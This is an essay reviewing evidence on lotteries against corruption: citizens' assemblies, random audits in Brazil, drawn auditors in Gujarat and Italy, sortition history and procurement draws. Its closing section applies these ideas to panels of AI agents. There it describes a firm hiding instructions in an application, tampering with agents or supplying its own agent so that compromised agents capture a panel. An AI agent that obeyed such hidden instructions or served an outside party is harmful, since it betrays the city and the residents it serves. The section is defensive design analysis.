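They also prove that, if enough volunteers of the right types come forward, a liar's gain shrinks as the pool grows, about as fast as any method can make it. But this is reassuring only for enormous pools, and in the example above their method does better than Goldilocks only once there are about 50,000 volunteers. It is also less fair to individuals. Across 47 real selections, the least favoured volunteer had an average 3.4 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with 8 per cent under Leximin. A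 second version keeps the chances that Leximin or Goldilocks would give and randomises everything else, but it is slower and solved only about half of the 86 selections.

None of these methods makes the panel as unpredictable as an Athenian jury. In at least half of the 47 selections, the volunteer most likely to be chosen was practically certain of a seat under every method tested, usually because the quotas left no alternative. If a quota required a young farmer and only one had volunteered, a briber who knew this could approach him before the draw. Organisers can prevent this by keeping the list of volunteers secret and by widening any quota that only one or two people can fill.

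Practitioners told Baharav and Flanigan that some volunteers misreport who they are. These volunteers tend to claim to belong to groups that volunteer less often, especially when the claim is hard to check, and they seem to act alone. A city that wants to limit this should set quotas mainly for things it can verify, such as age and address.

To show that the draw is honest, some organisers publish an anonymised list of 1,000 possible panels and then draw a number from 000 to 999 in public. Anyone can work out a volunteer's chance of being chosen by counting the panels that include that person. As with the port of Toamasina, however, a fair draw gives no information about people who never got onto the list.

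### Seven friends of a recruiter

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 had 99 members and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. A polling company recruited the members door to door. In early 2018 it emerged that one recruiter had instead found seven members among his own contacts (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, *Mini-Public Selection*, 2023).

The seven replaced members who had dropped out, and they joined about nine months after the assembly had voted on abortion, its most controversial subject. They could not have affected that vote, but opponents of the assembly's recommendations used the affair to question whether the assembly was biased. There was no sign that an interest group was behind the recruiter's actions, but such a group would only have needed to win over one poorly supervised employee.

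Replacements are a weak point because organisers often need them at short notice, after the public draw is over. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) is about choosing a set of alternates in advance. Organisers who do this can draw the alternates at the same event as the members, so they don't have to find replacements at the last minute.

### What organisers still decide

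The abortion debate in Ireland and the French climate convention show how much organisers can influence a panel after an honest draw. The French convention recruited its 150 members through randomly generated telephone numbers, with quotas for age, sex, education, occupation and region.

Whoever sets the question decides how much help the members will need. Ireland's parliament asked its assembly what to do about the Eighth Amendment, the clause of the constitution that had effectively banned abortion since 1983. The members could keep it, change it or remove it, and then had to say in which circumstances abortion should be legal. The French government asked its assembly how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". That question has hundreds of possible answers, so somebody had to decide which ones the members would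 hear about.

In Ireland, Laffoy and a group of academic advisers drew up the programme and chose the speakers. The assembly received some 13,000 written submissions, and 17 advocacy groups from both sides addressed it in public. Anti-abortion campaigners still complained that the choice of experts favoured the other side. In France, a governance committee planned the sessions. Its co-chairs were Laurence Tubiana, who headed a foundation that funds climate campaigns, and Thierry Pech, who ran a centre-left think tank. A haulage firm that wanted to steer an assembly on waste would gain more influence from a seat on such a committee than from bribing several members.

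The facilitators who run the discussion at each table can influence who speaks, which ideas go on the flip chart and when the group moves on. The French organisers divided the 150 members by lot into five groups, for work, housing, transport, food and consumption. Each group did most of the work on its own subject. All the members then voted on every proposal, so most of those voting on a proposal had spent little time on it.

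Lawyers then helped the French members turn their ideas into legal text. This was useful because the members wanted measures that parliament could pass, but it also gave the lawyers a say in what counted as feasible.

Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and other researchers who observed the convention concluded in 2022 that the organisers and experts had contributed a great deal, but that the members had kept their freedom to choose. The members rejected one proposal, a 28-hour working week, and approved the other 149. So many approvals could mean that the groups had listened carefully to one another, or that members seldom felt able to challenge a group that had studied a subject for months.

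### What governments did with the answers

In April 2017, 64 per cent of the members of Ireland's citizens' assembly who voted wanted abortion to be legal for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's recommendations and proposed a limit of twelve weeks. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters voted in a referendum to remove the ban, and later that year parliament legalised abortion up to twelve weeks. A government that asks an assembly for advice on several subjects can still choose which advice to follow. The same assembly also recommended fixed terms for parliament, which Ireland still doesn't have.

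President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit the French proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or his ministers. In June 2020 he accepted all but three of them, but over the following months the government weakened many of those he had accepted. The members had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, and the law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half. They had also wanted an extra tax on cars weighing more than 1,400 kilograms, and the government set the threshold at 1,800. When the members reconvened in February 2021, they gave the government's handling of their proposals an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

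The Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors large companies, described in 2021 how airlines, carmakers and advertisers had campaigned against the proposals. The campaigns focused on ministers and members of parliament, who would still be in office long after the convention's 150 members had finished their work. Selection by lot had kept the convention fairly free of lobbyists, but it did not protect those who had to carry out its proposals.

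A referendum, as in Ireland, makes it harder for a government to weaken a recommendation in private. It suits a clear question of principle much better than 149 measures on everything from insulation to advertising. For a set of proposals like that, the government could commit beforehand to answering each one in writing by a fixed date, and to disclosing its meetings with affected companies in the meantime.

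### A permanent council in East Belgium

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, which has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, made its assemblies permanent in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from those who have already served on an assembly, sits for 18 months, with a third of its members replaced every six months. It chooses the subjects for new assemblies of 25 to 50 people, drawn afresh each time, and tracks what happens to their recommendations. The regional parliament has to debate the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

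This takes two of the organisers' decisions away from the government. Ministers can propose a subject, but they cannot stop the council from choosing one they would rather avoid. They also cannot quietly ignore a report, because the council is still there a year later to ask about it.

The council is more exposed to influence than the assemblies, because its members are known for 18 months in a small community, and 13 of them can decide what an assembly discusses. A local company might gain a good deal by keeping a subject off the agenda. The council's support staff also stay while its members come and go. Still, both bodies can only advise, so a company might find it cheaper to wait and lobby the parliament. Larger places have since set up permanent assemblies, and de Azevedo and Gölz mention those in Brussels and Paris.

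### What is known about bribes and lobbying

No one is known to have bribed a member of the Irish assembly or the French convention, and there seems to be no record of a prosecution for bribing an assembly member elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the lot protects members. Most assemblies only advise, so a member's vote is worth much less to a briber than a juror's vote is to a defendant. Nobody appears to have looked for bribes systematically, and a successful bribe would leave few traces.

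Evidence of private approaches to assembly members is thin and mostly anecdotal. Open lobbying, such as the submissions in Ireland, and lobbying of governments after an assembly are better documented. No study has compared assembly members with elected politicians facing the same interest groups. Bagg argues, but does not show empirically, that the police can deal with cash and threats more easily than with career pressure.

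Existing assemblies therefore can't show whether a chamber chosen by lot would remain clean if it had the power to pass laws.

### Bagg's oversight juries

Bagg thinks bribery would be the smaller danger in such a chamber. He thinks lawmakers need years of training, during which members would build careers and alliances like other politicians. With shorter terms, they would depend on the facilitators who chose what to discuss first and explained the options. The facilitators would become some of the most powerful people in the country, and every interest group would try to capture them.

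In the city that licenses waste sites, the oversight jury he prefers might work like this:

1. The licensing officer grants the haulage firm a licence, and a residents' group appeals. The law could instead send every licence above a certain value to a jury automatically.
2. The city draws a jury from all adult residents. Service is compulsory, so no campaign can fill the pool with volunteers and no quotas tempt people to lie.
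3. The residents' group and the defenders of the decision each present their evidence over several days or, at most, a few weeks.
4. The jury answers one question, such as whether the officer favoured the firm at the expense of safety rules set out in the law.
5. If the answer is yes, the law either cancels the licence or sends it to a judge for further review.

The two sides do most of the teaching, so a facilitator has little room to steer the jurors. Bagg would vary the burden of proof with the subject. For a defence contract, challengers might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the supplier had manipulated officials. For a large merger, they might only have to show that it would harm the public.

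The arrangement still depends on who may bring a challenge. If a failed appeal prevented any later one, the firm could get a friendly group to bring a weak case and lose it. The law should therefore let other groups join an appeal, and cover the reasonable costs of those who win. The two sides also need comparable resources, since a firm that can afford ten expert witnesses would otherwise provide most of the evidence members hear.

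Bagg worries most that juries would add another body that can block decisions. They could delay reforms and give companies that benefit from the present rules another place to fight those reforms. Allowing juries only to cancel favours to private interests would reduce this risk, although a company could easily describe a reform as a favour to its competitors.

### The case for legislatures chosen by lot

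Defenders of lawmaking by lot agree that newcomers could not manage every subject at once. Alexander Guerrero proposes a separate legislature for each subject, such as health or farming, with 300 members serving staggered three-year terms. Members would hear from experts and the public before writing laws. Bagg replies that someone would still have to divide the money between health and farming, and that this may be the most important decision.

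Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont state legislator, would instead split the work among several groups. One panel chosen by lot would set the agenda, groups of volunteers would draft proposals, another panel would revise them, and a large jury would hear both sides and vote yes or no by secret ballot. A further panel would supervise the staff. This addresses the problem of facilitators well, because anyone who wanted to steer a law would have to influence several groups with different members. The final jury's task would be close to what Bagg wants, but it would still have to judge whether a law was wise, not just whether an official broke a rule.

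The political theorist Arash Abizadeh proposes keeping an elected chamber and adding a second one, chosen by lot, to check its work. Bagg prefers this to a legislature with no elected members because parties would argue openly about the agenda. He expects members of the chamber chosen by lot to follow the parties' lead on complicated bills.

Many defenders also argue that it isn't enough to show that facilitators could manipulate a legislature chosen by lot, because elected politicians can be steered too. Politicians rely on civil servants and lobbyists for information, and they need donors and party leaders to keep their seats. Bagg replies that voters can at least see who sets the agenda in an elected parliament and vote them out, whereas facilitators would set much of it behind the scenes.

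The defenders are right that the comparison should be with real parliaments. But the risks are easier to limit in a small oversight jury than in a national chamber, and a city can abolish a jury that goes wrong. It would be reasonable to try the juries first and to publish a record of every approach made to a juror, so that later debates about bribery can draw on some evidence.

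## Measuring whether lotteries reduce corruption

Corruption is hard to measure because both parties to a successful bribe want to hide it. If a city published the approaches made to its jurors, for example, the record would include only those the jurors reported. The number of recorded cases can even rise while bribery falls. Suppose officials take 100 bribes a year and the police discover one in ten, which gives 10 recorded cases. If a reform cuts the bribes to 60 but the police now discover a quarter of them, recorded cases rise to 15 and the reform appears to have failed.

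Researchers therefore look for traces of corruption, such as payments without receipts or the suspicious pairings of brokers and inspectors in Madagascar. Some kinds of corruption are easier to find this way than others. An auditor can see that a town paid for a clinic that doesn't exist, but will rarely notice that the builder later gave the mayor's son a job.

Governments also seldom introduce a lottery without other measures. Madagascar's customs service disciplined staff around the time it handed its draw to an outside company, so the new draw may not account for all of the improvement.

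Lotteries make it easier for researchers to measure the effect of audits. If a government draws 60 towns for an audit, the towns not drawn are similar on average, so any large difference that appears later probably comes from the audit. But this comparison doesn't show whether the government would have done better by picking the towns itself, which also matters when deciding whether to hold a lottery. Few studies have tested that.

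### Random audits: Brazil's municipal lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lot and auditing their spending of federal money. It holds the draws in public, together with the national lottery. The Office of the Comptroller-General (CGU) then sends ten to fifteen auditors to each municipality for a week or two. They inspect a random selection of projects to check, for example, whether a road exists or a school's lunches arrived. The CGU publishes the findings and sends them to prosecutors, the federal police and the municipal council. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, count 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities up to February 2015.

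In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan studied how voters reacted to the reports, using 373 mayors who could stand for re-election in October 2004. Because the lottery had decided whether each town's audit came before or after the election, they could compare mayors whose violations were made public before the vote with mayors who had the same number of violations but whose voters learned of them only afterwards.

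An audit before the election cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, or 17 per cent, if it found two violations involving corruption, and by almost 14 points if it found three. In towns with a local radio station, an audit that found no corruption raised the mayor's chance by 17 points. The average effect across all the mayors was too small to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence that voters used the information, but it measures votes rather than theft. The lottery also didn't decide how many violations a town had, so corrupt towns may have differed from honest ones in other ways. Ferraz and Finan controlled for several such differences, including education, population and political competition, and their estimates hardly changed.

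Avis and colleagues studied corruption itself. The CGU can measure corruption only in the towns it audits, but the lottery drew some towns more than once. In each lottery, the researchers compared towns that had been audited before with towns in their first audit, allowing for differences between states. The towns with an earlier audit had 7.9 per cent fewer acts of corruption. There was no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed forms.

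The average municipality in the study received 15 million reais a year from the federal government, and auditors' reports suggested that about 30 per cent of audited money was diverted. A 7.9 per cent reduction in diverted money is therefore worth about 355,000 reais a year per municipality.

It may seem odd that a past audit should matter, because a town that has just been audited is no likelier to be drawn again. In fact the CGU leaves it out of the next few lotteries. Avis and colleagues think mayors don't know their real risk, because the CGU has held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others. Mayors therefore judge the risk from what they have seen. The model expresses a mayor's estimate as

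(audits seen + a) ÷ (chances of an audit seen + a + b)

where a and b stand for what she believed at the start. Suppose she begins with an estimate of 15 per cent, held as firmly as if she had already watched 20 terms of office in which three towns were audited. If the auditors come in the next term, her estimate rises to 4/21, or 19 per cent. If they don't, it falls to 3/21, or 14 per cent.

Mayors also seem to learn from audits of neighbouring towns. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in towns with a local AM radio station, but had no such effect in towns without local media. Avis and colleagues repeat a blogger's story about a mayor who flew off in a small plane after the radio announced a neighbouring mayor's arrest.

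Fear of the law probably explains most of the reduction. A past audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20 per cent from a low base, mostly in towns that had a court. Avis and colleagues estimate from their model that the threat of legal penalties accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. A country that copied the lottery without Brazil's prosecutors might therefore see a much smaller reduction.

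The 8 per cent figure is the effect of one earlier visit, not of the whole programme. The comparison towns were in the same lottery, and many had heard about audits nearby, so the programme may have had a larger effect than the study could detect. But the study counts only the corruption that auditors found. Mayors might have learned to hide it better, although Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it.

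### Raising the risk from 5 to 25 per cent

Litschig and Zamboni (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, came closer to testing the threat of an audit. They designed an experiment with the CGU, which drew 120 municipalities in May 2009 and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit to 25 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent elsewhere. In 2010 the CGU audited the 30, and Litschig and Zamboni compared them with 90 municipalities that had faced the usual risk.

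In public purchasing, about 18 per cent of the audited money in the comparison group was involved in corruption. The higher audit risk cut this by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be between 4 and 17. Not all of the money involved in corruption was stolen, since a corrupt contract can still produce a usable road. Litschig and Zamboni's best estimate is that about 40 per cent of it is lost, which would mean a saving of about 4 centavos for every real audited.

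Almost all the improvement came from purchases in which officials could limit who bid. In the comparison group, about 37 per cent of these showed signs of corruption, and the extra risk cut that by about 19 percentage points. The rate for open auctions was lower, about 20 per cent, and did not clearly fall.

The higher audit risk had no detectable effect on health care, although there was much room for improvement. Half the households surveyed said that health workers visited less than the required once a month, and 63 per cent said the health post was usually closed when it should have been open. Litschig and Zamboni think this is because absence is harder to prove than rigged purchasing and less severely punished. Rigging a purchase leaves a paper trail and can lead to prison, whereas a nurse can dispute a patient's account of her absence and risks at most her job. Cash benefits for poor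 families showed few irregularities even without the higher audit risk, probably because neighbours and local administrators can see who qualifies.

The main weakness is that Litschig and Zamboni could not check whether officials had moved the corruption elsewhere or delayed it. The CGU audits federal money, so a mayor could have stolen from the municipality's other income instead, or waited a year until the risk fell again. The sample was also small, and the mayors knew roughly when the auditors would come.

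Audits may do less to discipline permanent staff. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that senior bureaucrats tended to keep their jobs after the same audits, even where auditors found corruption. Management improved only in the most corrupt municipalities, and only for about four years.

### Would chosen audits have worked as well?

The Brazilian studies show that audits can reduce corruption, but not that the CGU needed a lottery to choose the towns. In an Indonesian experiment that Litschig and Zamboni describe, the economist Benjamin Olken raised the chance of an audit of village road projects from 4 per cent to 100 per cent. The share of spending that went missing fell by 8 percentage points. Those villages knew that auditors would come, so the fall did not depend on uncertainty about who would be audited.

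Predictable audits can have a different drawback, because officials who know the timetable need to behave well only for the audits that matter to them. Puerto Rico audits its municipalities on a known timetable. According to Litschig and Zamboni's summary of a study by Gustavo Bobonis and colleagues, audits there shortly before an election cut corruption by about 67 per cent in the short run, but the effect had disappeared by later audits.

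Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) tested random choice more directly, in an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled its inspections of one group of factories and had to distribute the extra visits at random. The factories complied only slightly better. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator had chosen, because its staff had a good idea of which factories polluted most. Using a model, Duflo and colleagues estimate that chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

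Stone's argument applies to audits as much as to appointments. A lottery stops bribes from influencing which factories are inspected, but it also stops inspectors from using what they know, and in Gujarat that knowledge was apparently worth more. An inspectorate that can't be sure of its own staff could let them choose most of the targets and select the rest at random. The random inspections would also show what the staff were missing. If the chosen inspections found violations in 10 per cent of factories and the random ones found them in 30 per cent, that would be a reason to review how the staff were choosing.

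### Random assignment: the auditors of Gujarat

The same researchers had run the best-known experiment on random assignment. Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors reported only 7 per cent of factories over the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent were.

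The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned the auditors at random, so no factory could choose its own.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had a second team repeat a sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much factories normally differ. The comparison is convincing because factories were chosen at random for the new system, and the researchers could check the auditors' figures against their own.

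All the factories in the new system got the draw, the central payment and the checks together, so the lottery can't be credited with the whole 80 per cent, and the experiment can't show what its share was. The draw stopped factories from choosing a lenient auditor, but a factory that still paid the fee could have delayed it or offered a larger one for a good report. The central fund removed that pressure but could not stop a factory from paying cash on the side. The repeat measurements made such a deal riskier.

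An Italian reform better shows the effect of a draw by itself. Mayors and councils used to appoint the auditors who checked their accounts. Under a 2011 law, auditors were instead drawn from a regional list, though the municipality still paid them. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ended, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) could compare those that had switched with those still waiting. Municipalities with a drawn auditor increased their budget surpluses by about 9 per cent and their debt repayments by about 8 per cent.

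Those figures suggest that drawn auditors were stricter, though the figures measure sound budgeting, not bribery. Politicians have since taken back part of the choice of auditors. Since the end of 2019, councils with a board of auditors have elected its chair themselves.

Laboratory experiments can fully isolate the effect of the draw, but they are less realistic. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), the economist Klaus Abbink had students play firms and officials over many rounds. A firm could send an official money and hope for a favourable decision, but could not enforce the deal. When chance matched each firm with a new official in every round, bribes were almost half as large as when the pairs stayed together, and bribery led to bad decisions about a third as often. Random matching prevents partners from building up trust through repeated meetings. It would work less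 well where a broker can vouch for both sides, as brokers in ports often can.

China has combined random assignment with random audits on a large scale. In 2015 its central government told agencies to draw by lot both the businesses they inspect and the inspectors they send, and to publish the results. Officials call this "double random, one public". Because all three changes began at the same time, comparing businesses before and after 2015 can't show which one had an effect. Agencies can also inspect businesses with bad records more often, which makes the draw of businesses less random than the draw of inspectors. An agency could better measure the effect of drawing inspectors by lot if it introduced the practice in some districts a year before the others and chose the early districts by lot.

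### People chosen by lot

The evidence on sortition is much weaker, partly because few modern governments fill offices this way. Cirone and Van Coppenolle's study of the French budget committee is one of the few to use detailed records, including deputies' occupations, ages and party ties. Until 1910, groups of deputies drawn by lot elected this committee. Owners of land and capital made up between 10 and 30 per cent of the chamber over the period, but on average less than 10 per cent of the committee.

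In 1910 the parties took over choosing members. Wealthy owners then became more likely to get a seat, and deputies who had recently changed parties became less likely to get one. This fits the idea that the lottery had kept party leaders from using seats as rewards.

But the lottery can't be the whole explanation. If a fifth of the chamber were landowners, a pure draw would put about seven of them on a committee of 33. For a committee to have fewer, the groups must have preferred other people when they voted. The lottery may have broken up the alliances that would have helped the landowners, but Cirone and Van Coppenolle acknowledge that they have no comparison for the years before 1910. The reform also gave each party seats in proportion to its size, and the First World War left only one parliamentary term to study after the reform.

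The study also measures who sat on the committee, not whether they were honest. In 1888, groups formed by the same lottery elected the committee that considered a bill to help the Panama Canal company raise money. Its eleven members opposed the bill six to five until Charles Sans-Leroy changed sides. Prosecutors accused him of taking the company's money, but a jury acquitted him in 1893. Charles Baïhaut, a former minister, confessed to taking a bribe from the company in the same affair. Whether or not Sans-Leroy was bribed, the company knew who the committee members were and needed to win over only one of them.

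The University of Basel used lots to fill its chairs for much of the eighteenth century. It drew one name from a shortlist of three, hoping to reduce the influence of the city's leading families. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli lost two of these draws in the early 1720s, and the nineteen-year-old Leonhard Euler did not make the shortlist for the chair of physics. Both men left for St Petersburg. Despite the lottery, the chair of mathematics passed from Johann Bernoulli to his son in 1748.

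These stories are weak evidence about corruption. The Bernoullis were brilliant as well as well connected, so a son who succeeded his father may have deserved the post. To measure the lottery's effect, a historian would have to count how many new professors were related to the people who made the shortlists, before and after the lottery began, and compare Basel with a university that never used one. Even then, a drop might only mean that the families had moved their lobbying to the shortlist, as candidates did in Glarus.

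Experiments with volunteers avoid such problems. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues compared group leaders chosen by competition, by lottery, and by a lottery among the best performers. Overconfident people who won the post by competition were more inclined to abuse it than those who owed it partly to luck, probably because winners of a contest feel entitled to what they get. This is an advantage of sortition if it also holds outside the laboratory, but the leaders in the experiment held power briefly, over small sums, and nobody was trying to bribe them.

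Brazil's audits provide some evidence against sortition. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the auditors' findings to compare mayors who could run for re-election with mayors who could not. The mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less. This supports Landa and Pevnick's warning that people chosen by lot have less reason to behave, because they will leave office whatever they do. However, the two groups of mayors were not chosen at random, and mayors in a second term have already won twice and know the town hall better. The comparison also covers only officials who need voters' support for another term, not officials who need a mayor's support.

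Random audits could make up for some of the lost discipline. Avis and colleagues estimate that raising the chance of an audit by a tenth would cut corruption by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and by 9.3 per cent among mayors who could not run again. The figures come from a simulation, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that both groups would respond.

### Contracts by lot

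Governments can also award contracts by lottery. In *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?*, Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025) reviewed the evidence and found detailed evaluations of large-scale lotteries in only two countries, Ecuador and Uruguay.

Since 2009 Ecuador has used an online lottery to give small public works to registered small firms. Brugués and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of awarding contracts. Political connections helped firms most when officials could choose the winner, much less in auctions, and not at all in the lottery. Any fair draw nearly guarantees that last result, so it mainly shows that the lottery wasn't rigged, as lotteries in several Czech towns were. It doesn't show whether connected firms got away with worse work once they had a contract.

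Uruguay runs a similar lottery for small works, but the researcher who studied it examined whether it helped small firms grow, not whether it reduced corruption. Bangladesh had worse results. According to a World Bank evaluation cited by Estache and colleagues, larger firms set up several companies to get more entries in the draw, and some inexperienced winners struggled to finish their projects. Athenian jurors similarly collected extra tickets to improve their chances of being selected.

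Many auctions in Italy were in effect lotteries. *When can lotteries improve public procurement processes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2022) describes a version in which the contract goes to the firm whose bid is closest to the average. Suppose the government will pay at most 10 million and ten firms all bid exactly that. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one firm bids 9.5 million instead, its bid is the furthest from the average and it loses, so no firm has a reason to offer a discount. The economist Francesco Decarolis estimated that such auctions led to production costs about a sixth higher than ordinary auctions, in which the lowest bid wins. The government also paid more.

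A winner with high costs can sometimes pass the work to a better firm and keep the difference. That avoids some of the waste, but Heinrich Ries did the same thing when he sold the office he had drawn by lot in Glarus.

Estache and colleagues suggest a lottery between two finalists instead. An official who knows the market picks the two cheapest firms, and somebody else draws the winner. Without the draw, the official is corrupt with probability σ and lets his favourite charge the public for a setback that never happened, which costs D. Since a real setback would have occurred with probability θ anyway, corruption costs the public σ(1 − θ)D on average. With the draw, the public instead loses half the difference between the two firms' expected costs, c₁ and c₂. The draw is therefore better when

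σ(1 − θ)D > (c₂ − c₁) ÷ 2

Suppose four firms' costs are spread evenly at random between 8 and 12 million. On average the cheapest will cost 8.8 million and the next 9.6 million, so a draw between those two costs the public an extra 0.4 million. If an invented setback costs 2 million and real ones happen a fifth of the time, the draw is worth it when more than 25 per cent of officials are corrupt. A draw among all four firms would cost an extra 1.2 million and be worth it only if more than 75 per cent of officials were corrupt. With nine firms, the two cheapest are closer together on average, and the threshold for a draw between them falls to 12.5 per cent.

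The calculation is valid only if the firm and the official cannot make a corrupt deal after the draw, an assumption that Estache and colleagues state in the 2022 version. If the official still supervises the contract, the winner can bribe him afterwards to accept the invented setback, and the public pays for both the corruption and the lottery. A builder with two companies could also take both finalist places. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure in a real tender.

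Estache and colleagues also add random audits to the model. An official may name a single firm and risk an audit, or name two and leave the choice to a draw. If audits are frequent enough, corrupt officials will prefer the draw, and only honest officials will name a single firm, when it is clearly the best. But the government would then be auditing only honest officials and would be tempted to stop, and corrupt officials would go back to naming a single firm. They suggest using independent auditors who are required to continue the audits.

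### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the three uses of chance from best to least supported by evidence. It leaves out awarding contracts by lot, for which the evidence is about as thin as for sortition.

| Use of chance | Best evidence | Size of effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random audit | Brazil's lottery and the experiment with audit risk (Avis and colleagues; Litschig and Zamboni) | 8% fewer corrupt acts after an earlier audit; 10 points less purchasing money involved in corruption when the risk rose from 5% to 25% | Corruption may have moved to money nobody audits, and chosen audits may work better |
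| 2. Random assignment | The Gujarat experiment; Italy's drawn auditors | 80% fewer false passes in Gujarat, together with central pay and checks; surpluses about 9% higher in Italy | The Gujarat effect can't be divided among its parts, and the Italian one concerns budgets |
| 3. Sortition | French committee records (Cirone and Van Coppenolle); laboratory groups | Under 10% wealthy owners on the committee, against 10–30% in the chamber | No study here measures bribes taken by people chosen by lot |

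Several claims that advocates make for sortition still rest on history or theory alone. The claim that jurors are harder to bribe when they are drawn on the morning of a trial rests on Athenian accounts and simple arithmetic. The claim that the Venetian system could resist a bought faction rests on a mathematical model, as does the case for a lottery between two finalists. Nobody has set up oversight juries and compared them with career regulators to test Bagg's claim that the juries would be harder to capture. Nor has anyone shown that a legislature chosen by lot would take fewer bribes than an elected one.

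## Assigning roles and powers among AI agents

Suppose the city hands its waste licensing over to 40 AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans its own steps and uses tools such as email, databases and payment systems. Some agents propose decisions, some review the proposals, some approve them, and one leads by dividing up the work. Instead of paying a bribe, the haulage firm can hide an instruction in its application that makes an agent favour the firm, tamper with an agent's software, or supply its own agent. An agent that serves the firm for any of these reasons is compromised, and a panel is captured when compromised agents have enough votes to decide.

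Hardly anyone has tested lotteries among AI agents directly. Much of the relevant evidence comes from simulations and from academic conferences, where authors review one another's papers and some cheat.

### Which roles to fill by lot

A bad proposal does no harm until somebody approves it, so the city gains little by choosing proposers by lot and would do better to let the most capable agent write. But it should let every agent submit up to a fixed number of proposals, so that no agent can flood the reviewers or decide alone what they see.

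The city should draw the reviewers only after the proposer has fixed the text. If it drew them first, a compromised proposer could hold back a harmful licence until the lot produced a friendly panel.

Reviewers need skill to find the faults in a proposal. The city should favour agents that know the subject but leave enough to chance that no proposer can count on a particular reviewer. Each reviewer should serve for one proposal, and the proposer should learn who the reviewers were only after the reviews are in.

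Approvers have an easier job. They read the proposal and the reviews and vote on whether the licence meets the criteria in the law. An average agent can probably do this almost as well as the best one, and Stone's argument supports a plain lottery in such cases. A human officer needs a day or two with the file, which gives a briber time to approach them. An agent can read the file in minutes, so the city can draw the panel just before the vote.

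Leader is the hardest role to fill, because the leader decides which agent does what and a poor one can spoil everyone's work. If several agents are about equally good at leading, the city can draw one by lot each day and bar it from serving twice in a row. If one is much better than the rest, a person should appoint it and check its work. In either case, the leader should have no say over who reviews or approves the work.

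The city also needs software for drawing lots that no agent can alter, and a person to keep the list of agents in the pool. With a verifiable random function, each selected agent could prove that it was drawn.

| Role | By lot? | Pool | When to reveal the draw | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | No | Every agent, up to a limit on proposals | – | – |
| Review | Yes, weighted by competence | Agents that know the subject, except the proposer | To the reviewers once the text is fixed, to the proposer once the reviews are in | One proposal |
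| Approve | Yes, with equal chances | Every agent except the proposer, reviewers and leader | Just before the vote | One decision |
| Lead | Only if several agents are about equally able | Agents that pass a fixed test | At the start of the term | One day, never two in a row |

This allocation is a proposal. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

### Fixed panels and fresh draws

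Suppose the firm has compromised 8 of the 40 agents, and a panel of five decides by majority. These figures ignore the small effect of excluding the proposer, reviewers and leader from the panel. There are 658,008 possible panels, and compromised agents hold at least three seats on 30,072 of them. The chance of capture is 4.6 per cent, by the formula used for Venice. With a panel of 13, it is about 0.06 per cent.

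Those are the odds for one decision. If the city makes 100 decisions and draws a fresh panel of five for each, the chance that at least one panel is captured is 1 − 0.954¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If it draws one panel of five and keeps it for all 100, the firm has a 4.6 per cent chance of controlling every decision and a 95.4 per cent chance of controlling none.

| Arrangement for 100 decisions | Chance of at least one captured decision | Average number captured |
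|---|---|---|
| Fresh panel of 5 each time | 99% | 4.6 |
| New panel of 5 every ten decisions | 37% | 4.6 |
| One fixed panel of 5 | 4.6% | 4.6 |
| Fresh panel of 13 each time | 6% | 0.06 |
| One fixed panel of 13 | 0.06% | 0.06 |

The average number of captured decisions depends on the size of the panel, not on how often the city draws a new one. Redrawing the panel often spreads the same expected damage over many small failures, while keeping one panel concentrates it in a rare but large failure.

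Fresh panels are better than a fixed one when the city can undo a few bad decisions. If the agents issue month-long permits to store sealed containers, fresh panels of five would let through perhaps five bad permits in 100, and the city could withdraw them once it noticed. Panels with different members would reach different decisions on similar applications, which would help the city notice. A captured fixed panel would make consistent decisions, so it wouldn't alert the city in this way, and it might hear the complaints as well. A fixed panel also gives the firm weeks to compromise three agents whose names it knows.

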